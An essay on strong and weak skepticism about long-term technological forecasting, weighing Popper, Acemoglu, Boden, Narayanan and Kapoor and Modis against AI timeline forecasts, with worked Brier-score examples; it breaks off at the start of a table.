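# Strong and weak skepticism about long-term technological forecasting

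## What the dispute is about

Long-term technological forecasting is the attempt to predict, ten or more years ahead, which technologies will exist and how they will affect society. Strong skeptics hold that nobody can make meaningful predictions that far ahead, or that predictions about nearer events should take priority. Weak skeptics accept long-term forecasting but think the prevailing models, or the rates of progress that forecasters assume, may be wrong and can be improved. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) introduced these labels to sort the arguments over whether AI will transform society. The dispute is older, and scholars have also had it about wars and national borders.

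The dispute matters in practice because people now ask governments to act on claims about distant technology. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called on the United States and China to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the two governments strike a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors want a "verified slowdown", and one of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argued that delay would give society more time to prepare.

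The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction, but the plan depends on predictions. The group thinks AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and it forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively. It does not expect anyone to adopt the plan, but it presents the events that follow adoption in the story as its prediction of what would happen.

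An official could decline to act on a forecast about AI in 2040 for different reasons. She might think that nobody knows anything useful about AI that far ahead. She might find the forecast credible but think her department has more pressing work. Or she might accept the whole approach but think the forecast gets the pace of progress wrong. It is rarely possible to tell from a public refusal which reason applies. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Someone with any view of forecasting could have given that answer, even someone who fully agreed about the danger.

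### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini begin by distinguishing two groups by what they expect of AI. Transformationalists believe that its development will profoundly change society. Skeptics, a looser group, doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each position has a strong and a weak form.

Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, declared in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming, a point at which progress becomes so fast that human life as we know it cannot continue. He held that the technical process leading there could not yet be predicted and did not matter. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing almost exponentially and then leveling off. But each technology builds on the last and grows faster, so technology as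 a whole keeps growing exponentially. From this trend, Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will arrive in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini also count the technology executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI as strong transformationalists.

Their example of a weak transformationalist is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks the transformation is likely but depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible, neither of which is guaranteed.

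Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book, is the central figure among the weak skeptics. Modis argues that anything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit, and that Kurzweil has therefore mistaken the steep middle of an S-curve for an endless exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten. The systems theorist Graeme Snooks, another weak skeptic, thinks Kurzweil's models cannot support the conclusions Kurzweil draws from them, and wants to replace them with a more dynamic model.

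Fisher and Severini name the philosophers Margaret Boden, John Searle and Colin McGinn and the economist Daron Acemoglu as strong skeptics. Boden rejects both the singularity and the long-range thinking that goes with it. Acemoglu estimated AI's economic effects no more than ten years ahead and doubted longer forecasts of its effect on research productivity.

This typology comes from one paper, which describes its contrasts as stylized. The paper classes transformationalists as "strong" or "weak" by how certain they are about an outcome, but classes skeptics mostly by how much they doubt a method. Modis can therefore be entirely confident about S-curves and still count as a weak skeptic. On method, Modis is much closer to Kurzweil than to Acemoglu.

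Searle and McGinn fit worst as skeptics about long-term forecasting, because their doubts are mainly about AI. As Fisher and Severini present them, they argue that intelligence arises only from biological evolution, and that some feature of biology probably puts it out of reach of machines. Anyone who accepts this is committed to a bold long-term prediction that there will be no artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or surpasses human ability across a wide range of tasks) in 2040 or even in 2140.

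An older pair of labels avoids this confusion. In a 2005 book on expert political judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasted "radical skeptics" with "moderate meliorists", and he returned to them in a study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead. That study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues), describes radical skeptics as expecting long-range forecasting to become futile very quickly. Meliorists expect pockets of predictability among much that nobody can foresee. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) uses excerpts from the book to show that some people are radical skeptics because they think the world itself is unpredictable, and others because they think the human mind is unfit to find what order there is.

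Radical skeptics correspond fairly well to strong skeptics who say that long-term prediction is impossible. Meliorists correspond less closely to weak skeptics, because a meliorist can accept the prevailing forecasts. Both Bostrom and Modis could therefore be meliorists. Tetlock and colleagues were also writing about nuclear proliferation and borders, which people can discuss without a theory of machine intelligence.

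The dispute between strong and weak skeptics can be tested. Fisher and Severini list three questions that divide the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frames suit technological prediction, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall. They think scientific proof can't settle any of these. That seems too pessimistic for the question of time frames. Nobody can prove which time frame is appropriate, but one can collect forecasts made over different time frames and check how accurate they were.

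### Two claims joined by an "or"

Fisher and Severini define strong skeptics as people who believe that long-term predictions "cannot be meaningfully made or simply should not be prioritized" over nearer ones. This definition covers two beliefs, and a person can hold either without the other. The feasibility claim is that long-term predictions about technology cannot be better than guesses. The priority claim is that they should get less attention than short- and medium-term predictions.

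Fisher and Severini complicate the definition further when they write that strong skeptics point to serious roadblocks in the way of current AI development. If the roadblocks make the timing of AGI unknowable, they support the feasibility claim. But if they make AGI unlikely for many decades, they support a forecast, and anyone who relies on that forecast has given up the feasibility claim.

Boden plausibly holds both claims, which fit together easily. If talk about AI in 2040 is guesswork, spending time on it leaves less time for questions that people can answer.

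It is also possible to think long-term forecasts are informative and still give priority to nearer ones. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) come close to this view on one point in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda for AI forecasting that they developed with a panel of experts. They do not think distant prediction is hopeless, and they cite Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, as a good guide to semiconductors for nearly 50 years. But they judge that expert surveys are probably more useful for short- and medium-term forecasts than for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. They still consider those dates important because of the catastrophic risks involved, so their claim is only about where expert surveys are most useful.

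The AI Futures Project rejects both claims. Its members publish forecasts with specific dates and want governments to reorganise a whole industry around those forecasts.

Someone can think long-term forecasting is hopeless and still want precautions against distant dangers. An emergency planner, for example, might believe that no honest probability exists for an AI catastrophe in the 2040s. She doesn't take this to mean that the probability is small. Because nobody can rule the catastrophe out, it could be irreversible, and some safeguards take many years to build, she gives it at least as much attention as next year's problems. Fisher and Severini's scheme has no obvious place for her. She accepts the feasibility claim in full, which makes her a strong skeptic by the first half of their definition, but she might support the same precautions as Bostrom.

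Her case also shows why evidence against one claim may not refute the other. A good record for long-range forecasts would refute the feasibility claim, but a minister could still put present harms first. Even a very poor record would not by itself show that distant dangers should be neglected.

### Where the long term begins

There is no general agreement on how far ahead "long-term" begins. Tetlock and colleagues call the definitions "conveniently elastic". Gruetzemacher and colleagues define near-term as under two years, mid-term as two to five, and long-term as anything beyond five. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long-range forecasting* mentions ten years as one definition in use, and Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) counts only forecasts of ten years or more. In Tetlock's 2005 book, Muehlhauser notes, "long-term" usually meant three to five years,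 so those who cite its results against long-range forecasting are mostly citing evidence about a much shorter range.

Who counts as a skeptic depends on where the line for "long-term" is drawn. Under the 2020 research agenda's definition, Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is a long-term forecast, and Acemoglu is a practising long-term forecaster who reaches cautious conclusions. Under Muehlhauser's standard, the estimate is exactly on the boundary. Fisher and Severini give no number of years and discuss writers whose trend lines start at the Big Bang. They treat Acemoglu's decision to stop at ten years as a mark of strong skepticism.

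Whether the 2040 proposal counts as long-term likewise depends on which date is used. Its target date is fourteen years from 2026, which is long-term on any of these definitions, but the danger that motivates it arrives in 2030 in the proposal's scenario. Somebody who refuses to look more than ten years ahead could consistently accept the warning and ignore all the proposal's claims about the decade after the deal.

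A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and the event it predicts. A workable convention is to call horizons under two years short-term, those of two to ten years medium-term, and those of ten years or more long-term. The two-year boundary comes from the research agenda and the ten-year boundary from Muehlhauser.

### Forecasts, scenarios and scores

A forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave on average a 35% chance to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans.

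The panel also considered AGI, which the institute defined as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the price of human labour. The median expert put the chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 at 80%. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or sooner. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, though medians from separate questions do not strictly combine. The AI Futures Project puts the arrival of something more powerful in 2030. The panel and the AI Futures Project are far apart on the date, but theirs is the kind of disagreement a weak skeptic would have, because both accept that putting numbers on the distant future makes sense.

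A scenario describes a possible outcome without saying how likely it is. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office states that they are not predictions and does not assess their likelihood. Officials are meant to test a policy against each scenario to see where it fails. The scenarios look only four years ahead, but an emergency planner could use the same method for 2045. *AI 2040* mixes scenarios with predictions, so readers have to keep working out which sentences are meant as predictions.

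Much writing about the future falls between forecast and scenario. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) judge it "plausible" that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and therefore urge the president of the European Commission to order a preparedness report, ideally finished within six months. "Plausible" may be enough to justify such a modest step, but nobody will ever be able to score the judgment, because it fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 60%. Forecasts of vague outcomes are also hard to score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

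Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable cases. The set of cases they count as comparable is the reference class, and the choice of class can largely determine the forecast. In 1988, Tetlock and colleagues asked experts which of 21 candidates would declare themselves nuclear powers. Three did over the next 25 years (India, Pakistan and North Korea), which gives a base rate of about 14%. If the reference class is instead all of the world's roughly 200 states, including unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji, the same three events give 1.5%, and neither figure is a mistake. The choice is harder for AGI, because nobody has built it and people disagree about what it resembles.

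Once the outcome is known, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident errors score very badly. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, a crude benchmark for guessing.

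The average score over many forecasts reflects two abilities, calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events she puts at 80% occur. Resolution is the ability to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and averages 0.16. Another says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen. She is equally well calibrated but has better resolution, and averages 0.07.

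This makes the feasibility claim testable. If long-term predictions are no better than guesses, forecasts at ten years or more should show no resolution and should do no better than repeating the base rate. A test needs many forecasts and must account for their difficulty, since anyone can look good on easy questions. A single forecast settles very little. The experts' average forecast of an 11% chance that AI will have an impact comparable to the rise of humans by 2040 will get a Brier score of about 0.01 if that doesn't happen and 0.79 if it does. Even if it does, 11% may have been a sensible forecast in 2026.

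## The case that long-term predictions about technology cannot be made

Strong skeptics usually argue from general principles rather than from the scores of past forecasts. Most of their arguments, if sound, would show that forecasts of technology ten or more years ahead cannot beat guessing, without anyone having to collect the forecasts and check. The most ambitious argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who believed he had something close to a proof.

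### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell from them what must come next. He called this kind of theory historicism and had Marxism chiefly in mind. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument from the book's preface. Its core has three steps:

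1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known clearly how the internet would work, that would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a strict proof and offered one in a later book, where he argued that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

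The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses a story in *After Virtue* (1981) to illustrate why radically new ideas cannot be predicted. Predicting such an idea requires spelling it out, and whoever spells it out has already had it. In the story, someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

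The story supports step 2 only in the narrow sense that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it. To reach step 3, Popper needs to show that nobody can say anything useful about what future discoveries will make possible, or when, or at what price. The wheel example does not show this, because MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have correctly predicted that his descendants would move heavy stones with fewer people, without having any idea of an axle.

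People can sometimes forecast even the content of future knowledge. A detective who sends a blood sample to a laboratory can predict that by Friday she will know whose blood it is. She can't yet say whose, but she can give one suspect a 70% probability because she can list the candidates. Popper's argument is strongest when nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

Technology forecasters mostly predict capabilities and costs, which they can do without knowing the mechanism. An engineer who extended Moore's law from 1975 to 1995 could not have described all the manufacturing methods that would keep it going, but she would have been roughly right about the number of transistors on a chip. Vinge made the same kind of prediction when he declared the singularity certain and the route to it unimportant. Vinge could still be wrong, since he had much less evidence than the engineer, who had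 a run of measurements. But Popper's argument would rule out both predictions despite this difference in evidence.

Popper claimed less for his argument than some of his admirers did. The publisher Routledge quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan, who thought that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". In the preface, however, Popper allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He claims to have refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the events. His argument therefore threatens forecasts of technology more than forecasts of the number of pensioners, since few things depend on new knowledge as heavily as new technology does.

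The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also sets out two objections Popper had to the way historicists reason. First, scientists typically make conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". They can turn these into unconditional long-range predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Modern society, unlike the solar system, is not such a system. Second, historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds universally, but a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend needs an explanation before anyone can base an unconditional prediction on it.

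Popper objected to people who treated trends as laws and said that science had shown them the future. Kurzweil, who calls his trend the "Law of Accelerating Returns", is a clear example. A forecaster who gives a trend an 80% chance of lasting another ten years makes no claim about laws, so Popper's objection doesn't apply. The feasibility claim is much stronger than that objection, since it implies that no one's long-term probabilities can be better than guesses. Popper himself accepted that trends exist and that observing them can be useful in practice.

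MacIntyre's conclusions softened over time. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that social events lack, so the search for scientific explanations of society must fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that this view would make social science impossible. By *After Virtue*, MacIntyre was describing social life as a mixture of the predictable and the unpredictable. The chapter outline in Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition* lists three sources of unpredictability besides new ideas: people cannot foresee their own later decisions, they act on imperfect knowledge as players in a game do, and accidents intervene. MacIntyre contrasted these with the things people schedule, statistical regularities, and the constraints of nature and social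 conditions.

In *A Response to MacIntyre*, the philosopher Taylor (1972) agreed with much of MacIntyre's paper but attributed the unpredictability of many human events to self-interpretation: how people understand what they are doing is part of what the event is. A forecast about "work" or "privacy" in 2060, for example, uses words whose meanings may have changed by then.

Popper's case holds up best as an argument about which questions forecasters can ask. They can ask only about things they can describe, and some of what matters most about a technology may be things for which nobody yet has a concept. The essay *You can’t predict the future by inventing it* extends the worry to inventions that already exist. It responds to the physicist Dennis Gabor's 1963 slogan that the future cannot be predicted but futures can be invented, arguing that the most successful inventions change the world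 in ways nobody could have foreseen when they appeared. An engineer with a working motor car in 1895 would have struggled to foresee the suburb and the shopping mall. This seriously limits which questions forecasters can ask, but it does not show that their answers to the questions they do ask are guesses.

### How fast errors grow

Popper's argument applies equally to short-term and long-term predictions, which is a problem for strong skeptics. If nobody can foresee discoveries, next year's are as unforeseeable as those of 2046, yet most strong skeptics are willing to forecast next year. To reject only long-term forecasts, they need an argument based on something that gets worse with time, and the obvious candidate is forecast error.

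Small accidents can have enormous consequences. In August 1945 an American crew bombed Nagasaki because cloud hid their intended target, Kokura. The blog Roughly Daily credits Kyoto's escape from the atomic bomb largely to a holiday that a couple had taken two decades earlier, which no model of the war took into account. History is also path-dependent, meaning that early accidents decide which options are open later, so a forecaster who misses one may be wrong about everything that follows.

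A mistake about the rate of progress compounds too. Suppose a forecaster expects the performance of some technology to improve by 40% a year, and it improves by 30%. The ratio of her figure to the true one grows like this:

- after 2 years: (1.4 ÷ 1.3)² ≈ 1.16
- after 10 years: (1.4 ÷ 1.3)¹⁰ ≈ 2.1
- after 20 years: (1.4 ÷ 1.3)²⁰ ≈ 4.4

An error that makes a performance forecast more than four times too high looks much less dramatic when the forecast is of a date. Suppose a forecaster predicts that performance will reach a thousand times today's level in about 20 and a half years, and it takes about 26. She is about six years out on an event 26 years away, which is clearly better than guessing.

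Errors also accumulate more slowly when they are independent from year to year, because they partly cancel. The typical percentage error then grows roughly with the square root of time, so it only doubles when the horizon is four times as long. If a forecaster has the rate wrong, her errors don't cancel, because they are in the same direction every year.

The best reply to the argument from compounding is that some variables stay predictable for longer than others. Cloud determined which city the bomb destroyed, but by August 1945 it could not have changed who won the war. Almost everyone who will be 30 in 2046 is already 10 years old, so a demographer can more or less count them. Technology has both kinds of variable. Predicting which company will lead the AI industry in 2046 is probably guesswork, but a component's cost may be easier to predict if it has fallen steadily for decades.

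Philosophers of science have tried to explain why some things are harder to predict than others. *Reflexivity and fragility* compares two possible reasons. Reflexivity occurs when theorising about something changes it, as when a rumour that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. Fragility means that a causal relation is hard to predict because it holds only briefly or intermittently. After comparing cases with and without each feature, the paper concludes that fragility is what matters. If so, how far ahead we can predict depends on how long particular causal relations last, which no general argument can establish.

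To defend the feasibility claim on these grounds, a skeptic would have to show that every relation useful for predicting technology breaks down within ten years. Moore's law, which held for nearly 50 years, is a counterexample. A better argument is that Moore's law looks dependable in hindsight, but perhaps nobody can tell in advance which of many equally promising trends will last. Only forecasters' track record can settle whether that is true.

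### Acemoglu's ten-year limit

Acemoglu (2024) wrote for Project Syndicate that what AI will do in 20 or 30 years is "basically impossible to predict with any confidence". But he thought one could say something about the next decade, because most of the economic effects in that time must come from existing technologies and improvements to them.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by well under 1% over ten years. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that AI's effect on the productivity of the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks it automates multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. The paper takes both inputs from existing studies of which tasks AI can affect and how much it helps, but nobody can run such studies on the tools of 2045.

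But the technology can change within the decade. In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu wrote that doctors could benefit from AI in diagnosis and treatment, but only with models much more reliable than the language models of the time. Such models might arrive in the third year. If they count as improvements to existing technology, his premise holds, but his inputs are out of date, since AI now affects more tasks and may save more on each. If they count as a new technology, the premise itself is in doubt. Either way, his ten-year estimate includes a forecast of how much AI will improve, which he says nobody can foresee over a longer period. AI models have in fact become far more capable since 2024, though Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu was still giving about the same figure in June 2026.

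A forecaster has a stronger defence, which is that adoption is slow. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors and get the full benefit of them. If AI follows that pattern, a breakthrough in 2030 will hardly affect the productivity figures for 2034. The forecaster could then ignore most future inventions for as long as it takes the economy to absorb them.

But on this defence the ten-year limit is an estimate of how long adoption takes, which varies by technology. Airlines commonly keep an aircraft for two decades or more, so much of the fleet of 2040 is already flying or on order. New software can reach millions of people overnight, even if their employers then take years to change how they work. Acemoglu's reason therefore supports a separate limit for each technology, and for some the limit would be well beyond ten years.

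His 2034 limit also has no bearing on how large AI's effects will be after that year. Nor do his doubts about longer forecasts explain why his estimate fell far below those of even the weak skeptics, though Fisher and Severini say they make it unsurprising. An economist who also refused to look past 2034 could have used different inputs and predicted an upheaval before then. The words "with any confidence" also limit his claim. Someone who spreads her probabilities widely over what AI might do by 2050 is predicting without confidence, and she may still do better than a person who guesses.

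### Skeptics with predictions of their own

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden based her doubts on problems that AI researchers had not solved. In an interview for Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, she called the singularity nonsense because researchers were nowhere near simulating general human intelligence. She did not doubt that computing power and data storage would grow hugely, but she thought the field lacked ideas. In her view, nobody could build AI that truly matched people without a full theory of how the human mind works. Existing systems were very narrow, and most researchers had given up on building a single intelligence that could combine vision, language, learning and movement.

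Boden made a prediction despite obstacles like these, which could be a reason to make none. Asked whether AI could equal human intelligence, she said that it could in principle, but that in practice "it probably won't", because the project was too difficult and too expensive. According to Chace's *Professor Margaret Boden’s talk*, her main point at a talk in Cambridge was that people who think AGI may be created within the next century will be disappointed. A reviewer for Physics World took her book to argue that the singularity is possible in theory but will effectively never happen in practice. In 2018 she told the British Academy Review that robots would not take over, partly because they would not be intelligent enough and partly because they would not want to.

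These are rival long-range predictions. A century is more than twice as far ahead as Kurzweil was looking when he wrote in 2005 about the mid-2040s. The predictions also conflict with Popper's argument, because if nobody can know what we will discover, nobody can know what we will fail to discover. Boden thought that human-level AI needed powerful new ideas, so in predicting that it wouldn't come, she was predicting that people would not have those ideas in time.

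Boden could fairly reply that very hard problems tend to stay unsolved for a long time, so hers was a reasonable bet. It may have been, but such a bet uses a reference class and a base rate, so it is ordinary long-term forecasting. It also requires a judgment about which obstacles researchers can get around. In 2018 Boden said that AI programs did not understand language at all and picked their words from canned phrases or from statistics about which words appear together. She doubted that any system could see what was special about a goal the footballer David Beckham had scored from inside his own half, or find the language to describe it. Developers have since built single models that handle text and images on almost any subject, largely by learning statistical patterns and without anything like a complete theory of psychology. Even if these models do not understand what they write or amount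 to human-level AI, the lack of such a theory has held up progress much less than Boden's argument would suggest.

John Searle and Colin McGinn are even further from doubting prediction itself. In Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, a person in a closed room follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces perfect replies to questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. But a machine without understanding could still give perfect replies, take over most office work or direct an army. If "intelligence" means real understanding, his argument has little bearing on forecasts of what machines will be able to do. It implies a long-term prediction about AGI only if it also sets a limit on performance, which is how Fisher and Severini use it.

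McGinn reportedly doubts that anyone can meaningfully understand consciousness, and he and Searle argued that attempts to build something so poorly understood must fail. But evolution produced conscious brains without any understanding of them, so engineers may not need to understand them either. And if Searle and McGinn have shown that machines face a permanent limit, they have refuted the claim that long-term predictions about technology cannot be made, because such a limit would support a confident forecast however far ahead.

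### Probabilities without a method

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a more careful and narrower case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to basing public policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can defend such an estimate by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgment, and that all three defences fail.

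Car insurers can estimate risk well from the records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on which drivers they count as similar. The choice of reference class matters more in geopolitics, where the classes used for new nuclear states gave base rates of 14% and 1.5%, a nearly tenfold difference. For extinction caused by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt. They concede that AI extinction differs from the other cases only in degree, since no event has one correct reference class.

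Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when an event has no close precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable physics for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than asteroid modelling, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

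The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment. Estimates of the risk differed by a factor of at least 100 between some of the experts and forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records, the usual way to choose between them, don't help here either. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe her, because her skill at predicting elections would not carry over. They add that a record is very weak evidence of how well a forecaster handles rare events.

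They support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a true chance of one in a million, which is ten thousand times too high. How many forecasts would it take before F, the better forecaster, had a 95% chance of getting the better score?

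Under the Brier score, G's floor matters only for events whose true probability p is below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. For such an event, the floor worsens G's expected score by (0.01 − p)², or about 0.00003 on average. Averaged over all events, the gap between F and G is about 0.0000003. Random variation in the scores is far larger. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1 ÷ N). N must be about a trillion for this to be as small as the gap.

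The logarithmic score rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and it is more sensitive than the Brier score to differences between small probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, the average gap is about 0.000025, and the test requires on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of forecasts needed ten thousandfold under the logarithmic score and a millionfold under the Brier score.

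These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that F and G predict different events. If both predict the same events, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is 1% or more, and most of the random variation cancels out. F's advantage then becomes detectable after roughly 100,000 events under either score, about 1,000 of which have true probabilities below 1%. A tester could also check G alone by counting how many of the events it puts at exactly 1% happen, which should be about one in 200. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

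The conclusion about extinction survives the correction, because nobody has a thousand comparable events to test forecasters on. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the lack of a reference class, and the trillion forecasts add little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are plausible, though the effects are hard to quantify. Their argument about incentives is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think a forecaster who is unsure of the risk has reason to report the upper end of her range. Suppose she gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million. Her expected score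 is best if she reports the average, about 0.5%, which is near the top of the range. But 0.5% is also the probability that follows from her beliefs, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not doubt all long-range forecasting of technology. They think that forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on particular tests or economic effects, are more achievable and more meaningful, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of skill on others. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had together given a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as measured by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% on that definition. They therefore do not accept the feasibility claim, since the forecast's deadline was almost sixteen years away.

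They were bothered that the question's definition had become too weak to matter for policy. Anyone who forecasts AI faces this difficulty. Questions that a judge can settle cleanly tend to be about exams and benchmarks, while officials want to know about jobs, weapons and loss of control, which are much harder to define.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people who refuse to give a number still have an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". Readers will attach very different numbers to these words. A stated probability is easier to argue with, and two people who put the risk at 10% and at one in a million can at least ask what event in the next two years would bring their estimates closer. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that numbers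 make vague hunches seem more authoritative than they are, and that officials then turn the numbers back into vague hunches. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

A reader who commented on the essay argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no natural baseline. The baseline for asteroids is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one, but the companies that build AI also work on keeping it under control, as part of making a usable product. If a forecaster gives only a probability of catastrophe, readers therefore can't tell what the forecaster assumed about everyone's efforts to prevent one. Forecasters can partly fix this by stating their assumptions, as the AI Futures Project does when it predicts superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments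 act.

Another commenter pointed out that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would probably increase it. And if governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, they should presumably also check that those policies do good if the risk is high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. This argument is about political legitimacy and gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

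## The case that long-term predictions can be made and improved

Weak skeptics agree with Kurzweil that people can measure the long-term course of technology and predict where it is going, but they think he has chosen the wrong curve. The best evidence for their approach comes from the prices of products such as solar panels, plastics and beer. Researchers have compared thousands of forecasts of these prices, some of them 20 years ahead, with the actual prices.

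### Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil and Modis agree that each technology follows an S-curve, but Kurzweil thinks successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that a series of S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

The history of computer chips fits both Kurzweil's description and Modis's. In line with Kurzweil's, *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing and DNA, describes decades of exponential improvement in chips as many overlapping S-curves, one for each innovation. The history also fits Modis's because the early part of a large S-curve is almost exponential.

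Modis uses the logistic curve, which follows from a single rule: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field roughly obey it, since more rabbits have more young until the grass runs short. The rule gives

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to an exponential.

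Suppose that several technologies all start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5 and differ only in their ceilings:

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
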